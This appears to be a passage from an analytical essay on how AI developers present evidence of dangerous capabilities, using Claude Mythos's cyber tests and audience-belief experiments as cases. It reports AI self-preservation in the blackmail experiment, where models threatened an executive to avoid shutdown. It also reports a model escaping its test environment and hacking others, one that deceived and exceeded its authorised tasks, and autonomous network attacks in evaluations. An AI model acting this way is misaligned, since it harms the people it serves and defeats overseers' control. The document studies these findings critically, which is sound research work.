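The small-model tests had the same fault that Newport was criticising. A reader pointed out under his article that AISLE, the company that ran the tests, had given the models the faulty piece of code directly, often with hints. Mythos had started from the whole program. AISLE's report stated this condition, but Newport's article did not mention it. Newport also counted the experiment twice, because one of the people he cited was only passing on AISLE's result.

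### Which claims held

The UK AI Security Institute had early access and published its own results within weeks. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, it reported that Mythos solved 73 per cent of its expert-level hacking exercises. No model could solve any of them before April 2025. Mythos was also the first model to complete a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, which the institute estimated would take a human about 20 hours. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6.

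The institute had told Mythos to attack and given it access to the network, which had no defenders, so the institute said it couldn't tell whether the model would succeed against a well-defended system. Mythos also failed on an industrial network, but the institute didn't take this as evidence that it was weak at industrial hacking, because it had got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network. In May, Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that a newer version had solved the industrial network too, in 3 of 10 attempts.

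In June, the research group Epoch AI published the fullest independent review, *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). Epoch AI distinguished finding a flaw from writing an exploit, a working attack that uses the flaw, which the announcement had not done. Combining about fifteen benchmarks, most of them about exploits, Epoch AI estimated that Mythos was about 7 months ahead of the existing trend, with a 90 per cent interval of 3 to 13 months. This agrees with Anthropic's main concern, which Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) described in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* as the model's ability to combine flaws into complete attacks.

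The evidence on finding flaws was much less clear. Across 21 large organisations, the number of serious flaws on public record was 142 per cent above the 2025 average in April and 262 per cent above it in May. But Project Glasswing had paid for a huge amount of searching, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. A fairer comparison comes from curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, whose maintainers had already scanned it with several AI tools. Mythos found one more flaw, of low severity, and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was much better than the earlier tools.

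#### How severe the flaws were

In May, Anthropic reported how often Mythos's findings were false positives in an update to *Project Glasswing* (2026). Reviewers, mostly from six outside security firms, had checked 1,752 flaws that Mythos rated high or critical in open-source software. They found that 1,587 (90.6 per cent) were real, but only 1,094 (62.4 per cent) were both real and high or critical.

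Even among the real flaws, only 69 per cent deserved a high or critical rating, whereas in April reviewers had agreed exactly with the model 89 per cent of the time. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap, since April's 198 reviews give a confidence interval of about 84 to 93 per cent. The April sample was probably unrepresentative, because Anthropic sent reviewers the most severe-looking reports first. Tom's Hardware was right to distrust the extrapolation, but the problem was how Anthropic had chosen the 198 reports, not how few there were.

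Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* reports a further sign of overrating. Among 27 flaws that had received official public identifiers, Mythos had rated eight as critical, and later assessments upheld one. One of the other seven required the attacker to already have a privileged internal credential, which is hard for a model to recognize from the code alone. Help Net Security also notes that each trial in the Firefox comparison began with a crash that someone had already found, and that the test left out the browser's sandbox, a barrier that normally contains an attack. Both models faced the same conditions, so the jump from 2 to 181 is real, but it doesn't measure how often attacks on people's browsers would succeed.

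By 2 November there were far more confirmed cases. Anthropic's public dashboard (2026), which covers its other models as well as Mythos, listed 37,966 possible flaws. Outside firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 6,009. About five in six still had no outside review, and the software's maintainers had fixed only 629.

| Claim in April | Later evidence | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Thousands of unknown flaws | Outside firms confirmed 6,009 by November, counting all Claude models | Correct |
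| Thousands of high severity | 1,094 confirmed in open-source software by May; partners reported over 10,000 in their own | Probably correct, though the model overrated severity |
| A leap in writing exploits | About 7 months ahead of trend; first to finish the institute's simulated attack | Correct |
| A leap in finding flaws | More flaws on record, but far more spending; one minor flaw in curl | Unclear |
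| Severe consequences if such models spread | No wave of attacks at first; a rise in AI-assisted attacks by November, using known flaws | Unsettled |

The last row is the hardest to judge. A month after the launch, Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) reported that some security professionals thought the reaction was overblown. But Anthropic had withheld the model to prevent attacks, so the absence of attacks is weak evidence that the danger was imaginary. The sceptics have stronger evidence in OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which scored close to an early version of Mythos and went on general release without a catastrophe.

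Anthropic's announcement was more accurate overall than its critics expected, and anyone who followed Newport's advice to discount it would have missed a real jump in exploit writing. But the critics were right that outsiders could not have known this in April. Anthropic would have settled much of the argument in the first week if it had published a false-positive rate, how the 198 reports were chosen, and the results of a search by Opus 4.6 on the same budget.

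### The blackmail experiment

With Mythos the dispute was about capability. Anthropic's best-known demonstration from the year before concerned propensity, and there the contrived scenario matters much more.

*Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch, Wright and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 models from several developers by having them handle email at a fictional company. In the main version, each model had a goal, such as promoting American competitiveness. It then learned from its inbox that the company was changing direction, that an executive named Kyle would shut it down at 5 p.m. that day, and that Kyle was having an affair. The researchers ran the scenario many times and counted how often the model threatened to expose him.

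In tests of models that are now long out of date, Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash resorted to blackmail in 96 per cent of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80 per cent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 per cent. The models almost never did this when they faced neither a threat of replacement nor a conflict over goals. Telling them not to use personal information as leverage reduced the blackmail but didn't stop it.

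The researchers stated that they had deliberately closed off other ways for the model to reach its goal, and that they knew of no such case in real use. Many headlines reported the 96 per cent figure without these conditions, so a reader could easily have concluded that Claude blackmails almost anyone who tries to switch it off.

In a remark reported in 2026, an Anthropic researcher said that the point of the exercise was to have something to describe to policymakers, with results visceral enough to make the risk feel real to people who had never considered it. This is a candid account of a common motive, and it doesn't make the results false, but it does affect how to read the 96 per cent. If researchers revise a scenario until it produces something striking, the final rate partly reflects their skill at writing scenarios. The same problem arises when researchers report only their best run,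 except that here they are selecting among situations rather than attempts.

*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), by Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, criticises research on AI "scheming", in which a model covertly pursues its own goals, by comparing it with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. The ape researchers were sure that apes had learned to talk, and they collected striking anecdotes. But when Herbert Terrace reviewed recordings of his chimpanzee, Nim, he found that many of the signs imitated what the trainers had just signed. The paper argues that scheming research has some of the same faults, in that it relies too much on anecdotes, often lacks control conditions and a clear theory, and describes models in words that assume human motives.

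Not all of this applies to the blackmail study, which had many runs per model and a control condition in which the behaviour nearly vanished. The objection to the wording is stronger, because "blackmail" suggests a wish to survive, and a model trained on human stories may only be recognising a plot in which the next step is obvious. Claude blackmailed the executive in 55 per cent of the runs in which it stated in its reasoning that the situation was real, and in 6.5 per cent of those in which it said it was being tested. That counts against the idea that the model was playing along with an obvious test, though the researchers couldn't control which belief it stated.

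For the person whose email the model is reading, it may not matter whether the motive is survival or plot. It does matter how often the situation arises:

expected cases per year = sessions × share of sessions like the test × rate in the test

If there were 10 billion sessions a year and one in 100 million resembled the test, a blackmail rate of 96 per cent would mean about 96 cases a year. If only one in 100 billion did, there would be about one case every ten years. The experiment measured the blackmail rate in the test well, but it didn't measure how often real sessions resemble the test. A presenter could say, "In a fictional company that we built to leave the model few other options, it chose blackmail in 96 per cent of runs. We don't know how often anything similar would happen in real use."

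### Whether danger is good marketing

Quanta Magazine suggests that a company might make its product sound frightening because this is "the best advertising money can't buy". The suspicion was strong in Anthropic's case because the company was preparing to go public. The podcaster Rob Wiblin had argued that withholding its model Mythos was costing Anthropic an enormous amount of revenue. *Against credulous AI hype*, a forum post, replies that the model may not have been ready to sell, in which case announcing it without releasing it would build excitement at little cost.

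Economists treat an action as good evidence of what a company believes if the action would be much less attractive to a company that didn't believe it. Suppose the chance that a model is dangerous is 50 per cent. If nine in ten companies with a dangerous model would issue a warning, but six in ten of the others would also issue one to get attention, a warning raises the chance only to 60 per cent. If half of the companies with a dangerous model would delay a profitable release, but only one in ten of the others would, a delay raises the chance to 83 per cent.

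The restriction on Mythos was partly a warning and partly a delay. Anthropic gave up sales to the public, but it planned to charge participants for the model once their credits ran out, and it gained the attention of most of the world's large software companies. Simon Willison, an independent programmer, recognised in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026) that calling a model too dangerous to release is a great way to build buzz, but he still thought the caution justified. He relied partly on maintainers of Linux and curl, who had nothing to sell and had been saying for weeks that AI-written bug reports had suddenly become good.

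OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is harder to explain as marketing. Reuters reported in September 2026 that the company had dropped the model's planned October release after it fell short of internal standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within authorised tasks. Calling a model too powerful makes it sound impressive, but customers would hate a model that deceives people and exceeds its instructions. Still, the decision may have done OpenAI little harm, since it released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

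Costly acts also show only what the company believes, and it may be wrong. Some of its own staff may not trust it to keep bearing the cost. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), which draws on more than two dozen sources, reports that employees feared executives would choose profits over safety. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company might hold back "even when it costs us". A company that is holding back a model could support such a statement by publishing the model's planned release date and the test it failed.

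#### How a motive affects belief

Psychologists have found that people consider a speaker's motives. Eagly, Wood and Chaiken (1978) showed that a speech persuades people more when it contradicts what they would expect from the speaker's background or audience. By this reasoning, a warning from an AI company will seem unusually credible to people who think companies play down the dangers of their products, but those who think talk of danger helps sell the products will dismiss it.

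Distrust of a study's funder also leads people to discount good research. Kesselheim and colleagues (2012) sent American doctors summaries of trials of invented drugs, randomly varying the quality of the trial and its stated funder. The 269 who replied could tell good trials from bad ones, but their odds of being willing to prescribe a drug were about half as high when the summary named a drug company as the funder as when it named the US National Institutes of Health. They marked down excellent trials as well as poor ones. If lawmakers react the same way, a developer that tests its model rigorously will get little credit for it until someone else confirms the result.

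Disclosing a conflict of interest isn't enough to protect an audience from exaggeration. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) had people guess the value of coins in a jar with help from an adviser who earned more if the guesses were high. Advisers who had to disclose this exaggerated more, and the guessers didn't discount the advice enough to compensate. A developer that sells security tools should still say so, but an outside check will protect the audience better.

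### Outside evaluators

An evaluator with access to the model can run its own tests, as the AI Security Institute did with Mythos and later on the Zero Energy network. An evaluator can also check a developer's reasoning. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, reviewed a February 2026 Anthropic report on the risk of AI automating AI research. METR wrote in *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because a survey of staff who used the model was too small and too coarse to show much.

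Evaluators often work under poor conditions. According to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, some now get days with a model before its release, down from weeks. They may share a single connection with other testers and soon hit its usage limit. Good tests are also expensive. One evaluator wanted to build a benchmark from serious, unpublished software flaws, which sell for $50,000 to $100,000 each, and would have had to bid against the governments of Russia and North Korea.

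Short access to a model increases uncertainty, and a presenter can calculate by how much. GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours per run on Zero Energy, so an evaluator who had four days and could do only one run at a time would complete about six. Even if the model succeeded in all six, its true success rate could plausibly be as low as 61 per cent.

Even a good evaluator may not have hard enough tests. METR (2026) gave Claude Mythos 5, a successor to Mythos Preview, 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to quickly establish an upper limit on the model's abilities, but couldn't find one. METR still judged the model unlikely to be able to fully automate research projects lasting several weeks, but based this partly on past trends and a small amount of information from Anthropic. A developer that announced only "METR checked our model" would hide that the judgment didn't rest on test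 results alone.

Evaluators also need the developer's goodwill. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, told Axios that because companies give access voluntarily, "you have to stay on their good side". METR's critical review shows that evaluators can still disagree in public. But an audience can't see whether an evaluator softened its criticism or a company stopped inviting an evaluator. A legal right of access would reduce this pressure.

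To prevent confusion, evaluators should identify the exact version they tested. Epoch AI found that much of the argument over whether Mythos was better than GPT-5.5 arose because some people had tested an early version and others the stronger one that partners received. Evaluators should also publish their own findings rather than leave this to the developer. A day after releasing the Mythos *System Card* (2026), Anthropic corrected its account of findings by Eleos AI Research, an outside group, to match the latest version of the group's report. In the same revision, it removed a quotation from Opus 4.6 that it had attributed to Mythos.

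### Expert witnesses

A developer that can't let outsiders run the model can show the full evidence to a few experts and let them speak freely about it. For the example model, a network specialist could read the logs of all 40 runs before the briefing, then answer lawmakers' questions there. She could confirm that the developer hadn't helped the model partway through, and say whether an ordinary security team would have noticed the intrusion.

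The best check on the claims about Mythos probably came from curl's lead maintainer, who knew the code better than anyone, could tell a real flaw from a false alarm, and was free to say he was unimpressed. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, was more enthusiastic. It compared the model to an elite security researcher but added that the model had found no entirely new kinds of flaw. Neither assessment is representative alone, because curl had already received unusual scrutiny and Mozilla was a partner in the project.

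An expert who only reads logs depends on the developer to supply all of them. Audiences also tend to assume expertise is broader than it is, and a network specialist may know little about how language models behave. The presenter should therefore tell the audience who chose the expert, who paid her, what she saw, and whether a confidentiality agreement limits what she can say. If the developer chose her, a lawmaker can ask for a second expert chosen by the committee.

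### Published fingerprints

Sometimes nobody outside can safely see the evidence yet. A developer can then publish a cryptographic fingerprint, or hash, of the file it is withholding. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of characters. Changing a single comma gives a completely different string, and nobody can feasibly work backwards to the file or construct another file with the same fingerprint. The procedure for the example model would be:

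1. Before the briefing, the developer puts the logs of all 40 runs and its description of the flaw into one file and publishes the file's fingerprint.
2. It holds the briefing and keeps the file secret until the update is out.
3. It releases the file. Anyone can compute the fingerprint and see whether it matches.

A developer can publish a cryptographic fingerprint of its evidence when it makes a claim, then release the evidence later. If the two match, the developer had exactly that evidence when it made the claim and hasn't improved it since. In April, Anthropic published fingerprints for software flaws it couldn't yet describe, promising to reveal each one within 135 days of reporting it to the software's maker. By November, its dashboard listed 7,349 fingerprints.

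A fingerprint proves that a file existed, but not that its contents are true. A developer could also publish fingerprints of many predictions and later reveal only the ones that came true. Anthropic's list guards against this by keeping withdrawn entries visible and labeled. With the example model, the fingerprint would show that the developer hadn't altered the 40 logs, but not that it had made only 40 runs. To show that, the developer would need something like Palisade's practice of recording every model call with an outside provider.

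A short secret can be guessed from its fingerprint. If the companies behind the December cryptography statement had published the fingerprint of a file containing only the name of a broken algorithm, anyone could have hashed the names of all the common algorithms and looked for a match. Adding a long random string to the file before hashing it prevents this.

Anthropic says the commitment dates on its list come from its own records and can be earlier than the day a fingerprint was first listed. For those entries, readers still have to trust the company's claim that it knew about a flaw by a certain date. A developer can avoid this by posting the fingerprint somewhere it can't edit, such as a newspaper or a public archive.

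Checking a claim against its fingerprint can also take months. The deadline for revealing one flaw, which Anthropic reported on the day of the Mythos announcement, was 20 August. By early May, officials in several countries had already met with banks about the risk, and the White House was considering rules for releasing new models.

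## Testing what the audience came to believe

Outside checks can take months, but a developer can find out within days what people concluded from a demonstration by asking them questions that have correct answers. The developer of the example model knows how often the model broke in, so it can ask people to guess how often and compare their guesses with the actual rate.

### How to run the test

1. Recruit people who resemble the intended audience and haven't seen the demonstration.
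2. Ask all of them the same questions before they watch anything.
3. Assign each person at random to one version of the demonstration, or to a control group that watches an unrelated video of the same length.
4. Ask the questions again straight afterwards.
5. Ask them once more about four weeks later, without showing the demonstration again.

With random assignment, only luck can make the groups differ at the start. If people could choose a version, the most anxious might all pick the same one. The test needs a control group because answers can change without any demonstration, for example when a big hacking story breaks during the test or when people think harder about a question the second time. Answering the early questions makes people notice what they will be tested on, so a cautious developer could skip those questions for half of each group and see whether the later answers differ.

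The questions need more care than the procedure. For the example model, the developer could ask the audience how many times out of 10 the model broke into the test network when it was undefended, and how many times when defenders were active. It could also ask how the model compares with a professional human attacker. The correct answer is that the developer hasn't tested this, so anyone who answers "much better" is imagining a result.

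Someone who has just heard "6 of 10" can repeat it without understanding it. At least one question should require people to apply what they learned, for example by estimating how many of ten defended networks similar to the test network the model would probably get into.

Survey wording can also conflate what a model can do with what is likely to happen. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, first asked people how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" various problems. They later realised that this question might combine several judgements, so they asked separately about AI's capability, the likelihood of each outcome in the next ten years, and how great its impact would be.

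Outside experts should check a test's answer key before the audience takes it. For *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026) wrote 24 short scenarios about imaginary AI tools, each meant to illustrate one kind of failure. After eight experts judged the scenarios, the researchers reclassified two and accepted additional answers for four more. Most of the 960 Americans surveyed recognised failures visible in a chatbot's output, such as made-up facts, but many missed those that began with the developer's choices about data or release. A demonstration shows only output, so its viewers may miss the same kinds of failure.

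### The example model with invented answers

Suppose 400 people take part, 100 in each group, and these are their average guesses straight after watching. The signed error is the average guess minus the correct answer.

| Group | No defenders (correct: 6 of 10) | Signed error | Active defenders (correct: 1 of 10) | Signed error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control group | 4 | −2 | 3 | +2 |
| Dramatic version | 7 | +1 | 6 | +5 |
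| Softened version | 3 | −3 | 1 | 0 |
| Version with stated conditions | 6.5 | +0.5 | 2 | +1 |

The dramatic version misled people about defended networks, and the softened version misled them about undefended ones. A developer that asked people only about undefended networks would think the dramatic version was nearly accurate, and one that asked only about defended networks would think the softened version was completely accurate.

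Compared with the control group, viewers of the dramatic version had more accurate beliefs about undefended networks, and viewers of the softened version had more accurate beliefs about defended ones. Only the version with stated conditions made people's beliefs more accurate about both.

In the real tests, defenders stopped five of every six break-ins that would otherwise have succeeded. People who saw the dramatic version guessed, on average, that 7 in 10 break-ins would succeed without defenders and 6 in 10 with them, which implies that defenders stop only one in seven. A lawmaker who believed this would see little reason to pay for monitoring and would put the expected harm at $360 million a year instead of $60 million. The version with stated conditions is more accurate but still not good enough, because its audience's guess of 2 in 10 against defenders doubles the expected harm to $120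 million. The developer could reword it and test it again.

The average guess can be close to correct even when every viewer is far off. If half the viewers of the version with stated conditions guessed 10 for undefended networks and half guessed 3, the average would be 6.5, near the correct answer of 6, although every viewer would be off by at least 3. The developer should therefore report the average size of the errors, ignoring their sign (3.5 in this example), as well as the signed error (0.5).

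The number of participants limits how small an error the audience test can detect. If individual guesses have a standard deviation of 2.5, the average of 100 guesses has a margin of error of about 0.5. The errors of 5 and 3 are far too large to be luck, but the error of 0.5 could be. With 20 people in each group, the margin would be more than 1. The correct answers are also only the model's test results, and its true success rate without defenders could plausibly be anywhere from 31 to 83 per cent. Someone who guesses 7 may therefore be right about the true rate despite being wrong about the test result.

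Such a test is cheap for a large developer. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* reports paying participants $16.50 each for a session averaging 38 minutes. At that rate, paying 400 people would cost $6,600.

The follow-up four weeks later shows what people retained. Suppose viewers of the version with stated conditions now guess 6 and 4. They would have remembered the break-in but largely forgotten what the defenders did, perhaps because they watched a success but read about the failures in a caption. The developer could add footage of defenders stopping a run. It should also check that similar shares of each group returned, since people who found a version upsetting or dull may have been less likely to come back.

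A presenter can't easily divide a congressional committee into random groups, but can test the versions on former staff or local officials beforehand. After the briefing, the presenter can give the committee a card with three of the questions.

### What studies of AI messages have measured

Measuring worry can't replace these questions, because worry can rise whether people's beliefs become more accurate or less. Suppose one viewer raises her guess for undefended networks from 1 to 6, and another raises his guess for defended networks from 1 to 6. Both may leave equally alarmed, even though sheorrected a mistake and he made one. Most research on AI messages has measured worry, agreement or persuasion, which wouldn't distinguish these two viewers.

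#### The Harvard event

On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard, followed by a longer conversation with a physicist who raised counterarguments. About 180 people attended, and 89 completed a survey both before and after the event. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that the median estimate of existential risk rose from 50 to 70 per cent.

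The median makes the change look larger than it was. People chose from seven ranges, and the median moved from the middle of one range to the middle of the next. The average rose only from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. Of the 89 people, 54 gave the same answer both times, 29 raised their answer and 6 lowered it.

The study had no control group, and the audience was self-selected. The paper acknowledges that some people may have felt social pressure to give a higher number after the talk, though the survey was anonymous. Soares, the speaker, is also one of the paper's two authors, so he helped to assess his own talk.

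People also became more confident in their estimates, especially those who had known little about the subject. The paper treats this as a sign that they had updated their beliefs and gained clarity. That may be so, but a persuasive talk for a false claim would also make newcomers more confident. Among the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimate and two lowered it, but ten people are too few to show much.

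#### The "Doomsday" packet

The experiment on human-like language had stronger controls for its main question because the researchers randomly assigned people to the two kinds of wording. The wording made little or no difference to readers' views. The researchers also had a separate group of 97 people read a "Doomsday" packet of excerpts about catastrophic risks, to check that a single reading session could change opinions at all.

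Readers of the packet came to see AI's effect on society less positively and had less confidence in safety testing. Surprisingly, given that the packet was about severe dangers, the evidence was inconclusive on whether they became more worried about humans losing control of AI.

The result on safety testing is weaker than it looks. The researchers compared the Doomsday readers' answers with the same readers' earlier answers, not with other groups' answers, and they asked different questions about testing before and after. The readers may have given more pessimistic answers because the questions changed. The question about AI's effect on society was the same both times, so the change in those answers is easier to trust.

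The researchers also excluded 85 of the 900 responses, which came from people who got fewer than 7 of 9 reading-comprehension questions right. That is sensible in a study of how wording affects people who have understood a text. A developer testing a demonstration should keep such people in, because the developer needs to find viewers who misunderstood it.

#### Experts who read about AI risk

Experts' minds may be harder to change, but the evidence is thin. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI researchers and engineers and randomly assigned each person one of four readings. Three were warnings, including a vivid near-future scenario, and the fourth was a magazine article about AI that didn't mention existential risk. Before and after reading, participants rated nine statements, such as "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally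 overstated". Concern rose slightly, but not by enough to rule out chance.

Only 87 people got past the reading, about 22 per text. A simple comparison of two groups that small can reliably detect only effects above roughly d = 0.85. Field would have needed about 190 people per text to detect an effect of 0.29, the average for a fear appeal. The experiment therefore doesn't show that warnings fail to change experts' views.

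#### Message tests

Campaigners test their messages too, usually to find the most persuasive one. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of focus groups in July and August 2026, in which listeners continuously rated a script about AI. The first script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies. Liberals found these warnings fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't. The second script instead described a real incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and hacked others. Many listeners were horrified, and catastrophic risks no longer seemed implausible to them.

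The incident may well have made the difference, but this is uncertain because Engagious had also replaced one of the weaker arguments and added a passage admitting that the subject sounds like science fiction, and there was no control group. Listeners responded by mentioning *Terminator* and other films. Nobody seems to have checked what they thought the model had done, how often they thought such things happen, or whether they had confused the incident with a film.

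In the first round, people supported the proposed safety rules whether or not they worried about catastrophic risks. Support for a policy is therefore a poor measure of how much danger people perceive.

Trippenbach and colleagues had a larger sample and a stricter method. They showed each participant 15 sets of four messages and asked which message in each set was the most compelling and which the least. Messages about jobs and children ranked highest, and messages about existential risk ranked lowest. Forced choices rank messages well, but they don't show whether even the top-ranked message would lead anyone to act.

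The paper also explains that people judge a harm to be more common when examples come easily to mind, and it recommends vivid stories of present-day harm to make AI a political issue, "regardless of how common they may be". That could be effective campaigning, but a test with known answers would count the resulting overestimates of how common those harms are as errors.

#### Headlines about catastrophe

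Hoes and Gilardi ran the best designed of these studies, three experiments with 10,800 participants in total. They registered their hypotheses in advance and randomly assigned people to read news headlines about AI catastrophe, immediate harms or benefits, or to a control group that read none. The catastrophe headlines raised people's rating of AI's capability to cause catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but didn't consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, such as bias and misinformation. This offers some reassurance to developers who fear that one alarming demonstration will distract people from those harms.

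But even these experiments can't show whether the catastrophe headlines made people's beliefs more accurate. None of the studies of AI messages described here compared people's beliefs about a capability with a measured result, or checked weeks later what people remembered.

Developers also shouldn't assume that letting people try a model will alarm them. In *Rage Against the Machine?*, Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024) had British adults use generative AI in an online experiment with 1,041 people. Using it didn't make them feel at greater personal risk, and their attitudes to the technology became more positive. Ordinary use is very different from asking an unguarded model how to plan an attack, but the result is a good reason to test interactive and recorded demonstrations separately.

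### Correcting errors

If the developer discovers a mistake after the demonstration, it has to change beliefs that people already hold. Suppose it finds that its testers had accidentally left a password on the network in two of the six successful runs. It should discard both runs, which leaves 4 successes in 8 valid runs and lowers the success rate from 60 to 50 per cent.

A useful correction would give the old figure, the new one, the reason for the change, and whether the advice is still the same:

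> We reported that the model broke into an undefended test network in 6 of 10 runs. In two of those six, our testers had left a password where the model could find it. Without those two runs, the result is 4 of 8. Companies should still install the update.

The correction also has to reach the people who saw the original. If 1,000 people came to believe the figure was 60 per cent and only 100 of them read the correction, the average belief falls only to 59 per cent, even if all 100 accept it. The developer should write directly to the committee it briefed and to the journalists who covered the briefing, since few of them will reread an old web page. It can then ask some of these people the original questions again to see whether the correction worked.

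Depending on what they are selling, developers may be quicker to correct errors that made the model look safe than errors that made it look unsafe, or the reverse. An outside evaluator with the full logs could publish corrections for both kinds of error.

### Updating after the model or its safeguards change

An accurate demonstration can also become misleading if a newer version of the model does better, as Mythos did within weeks.

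Every claim should include a date and the exact version of the model. The developer can say in advance what would make it repeat the tests. For the example model, the obvious triggers are a new version, much better attack tools, a jailbreak that defeats the safeguards, and an update to the vulnerable program. A jailbreak is the most urgent because it could suddenly invalidate "0 of 20 with safeguards on", the result that may have reassured people most.

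A change in test results may be due to chance. Suppose that three months later the model gets past active defenders in 4 of 10 runs instead of 1 of 10. Taken at face value, this would raise the expected harm from $60 million a year to $240 million. But even if the true rate hadn't changed, two sets of 10 runs with five successes in total would differ by at least three successes about 30 per cent of the time. The developer should run more tests before announcing a fourfold increase or, if the matter is too urgent to wait, say that the change could be luck.

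### Whether false alarms weaken later warnings

If a developer warns of attacks that never come, people may ignore its next warning. Nobody seems to have tested this with AI, but researchers have studied it with weather warnings for many years.

In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*, LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) had students play the manager of a company that salts roads. On each of 60 nights, they could pay $1,000 to salt the roads or risk a $5,000 penalty if the temperature fell below freezing. A computer advised them when to salt. For some groups, it recommended salting even when freezing was unlikely, and for others, only when freezing was fairly probable.

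| Adviser recommends salt when the chance of freezing is at least | Recommendations | False alarms | Freezing nights missed (of 18) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56 | 38 (68%) | 0 |
| 20% | 45 | 29 (64%) | 2 |
| 30% | 30 | 18 (60%) | 6 |
| 40% | 15 | 8 (53%) | 11 |

Students with the most cautious adviser trusted it least and made the worst decisions. But reducing false alarms helped only up to a point, because the least cautious adviser missed most of the freezing nights. Raising the threshold from 20 to 30 per cent made no significant difference to trust, compliance or decision quality. The headline of Insurance Journal's *How ‘Crying Wolf’ in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015) therefore overstates the effect.

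Telling the students the probability of freezing worked better than reducing false alarms. With the 20 per cent threshold, it made them more likely to follow the advice and closed nearly half the gap between their decisions and the best possible ones. This is probably because a mild night makes the advice to salt the roads look wrong, but doesn't contradict "there is a 30 per cent chance of freezing".

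The experiment is only a rough guide to how people respond to AI warnings. The students made 60 decisions and learned the result of each immediately, while a lawmaker may hear a few AI warnings a year and wait months to learn whether they were justified. More than half of the recommendations were false alarms even in the best group, so the experiment can't show how people respond to a source that is usually right.

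#### Evidence from tornadoes

About three quarters of tornado warnings in the United States are false alarms. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 and found that they killed more people in areas where a larger share of warnings were false alarms. An increase of one standard deviation in that share was associated with 12 to 29 per cent more expected deaths. Deaths are a better measure than people's accounts of what they would do, though the areas may have differed in ways the study couldn't account for.

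Surveys are less consistent. *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (Trainor, Nagele et al., 2015) found that a county's actual false-alarm rate predicted how people responded to warnings but didn't predict what they thought the rate was. *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019), a survey of 4,162 people in the southeastern states, found that the actual rate didn't predict whether people took protective action. Respondents thought the warnings were more accurate than they were. *False Alarms and Missed Events* (Ripberger, Silva et al., 2015) found that people who considered the warnings inaccurate trusted the National Weather Service less, and that those who trusted it less were less likely to say they would act on a future warning.

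False alarms probably weaken later warnings, but the size of the effect varies between places, and nobody can yet predict it for AI. Staying silent to protect one's reputation is also risky, as the missed freezing nights show. UCL Warning Research Centre's *False alarms and near misses* (2023) advises agencies to be open, because openness can reduce scepticism and help people trust both the message and its source.

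#### What counts as a false alarm

People disagree about what counts as a false alarm, as Trainor and colleagues found with tornadoes. False alarms are even harder to define with AI because a warning that worked can look false, as may have happened with GPT-2.

The developer of the example model expects about 20 break-ins a year among the 5,000 companies that use the vulnerable program. If all of them install the update, there should be about 7. Someone who sees 7 break-ins and doesn't know about the update might conclude that the developer exaggerated the risk about threefold. Comparing companies that updated with similar ones that didn't would help show whether the developer exaggerated.

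Even if nobody installs the update, 4,980 of the 5,000 companies should avoid a break-in that year. Each of them could think the warning was a false alarm, although installing the update was still sensible. The developer can prepare them for this by including the individual risk, 1 in 250, in the original warning.

It should also publish a range. Because it ran only 10 tests against defenders, the true number of break-ins could plausibly be anywhere from about 4 to 80 a year, even if its other assumptions are right. If it predicts "20 break-ins" and 6 happen, it will seem to have exaggerated the danger. If it predicts "probably between 4 and 80, and fewer if companies install the update", 6 is within the range, and 150 would show it had underestimated the danger.
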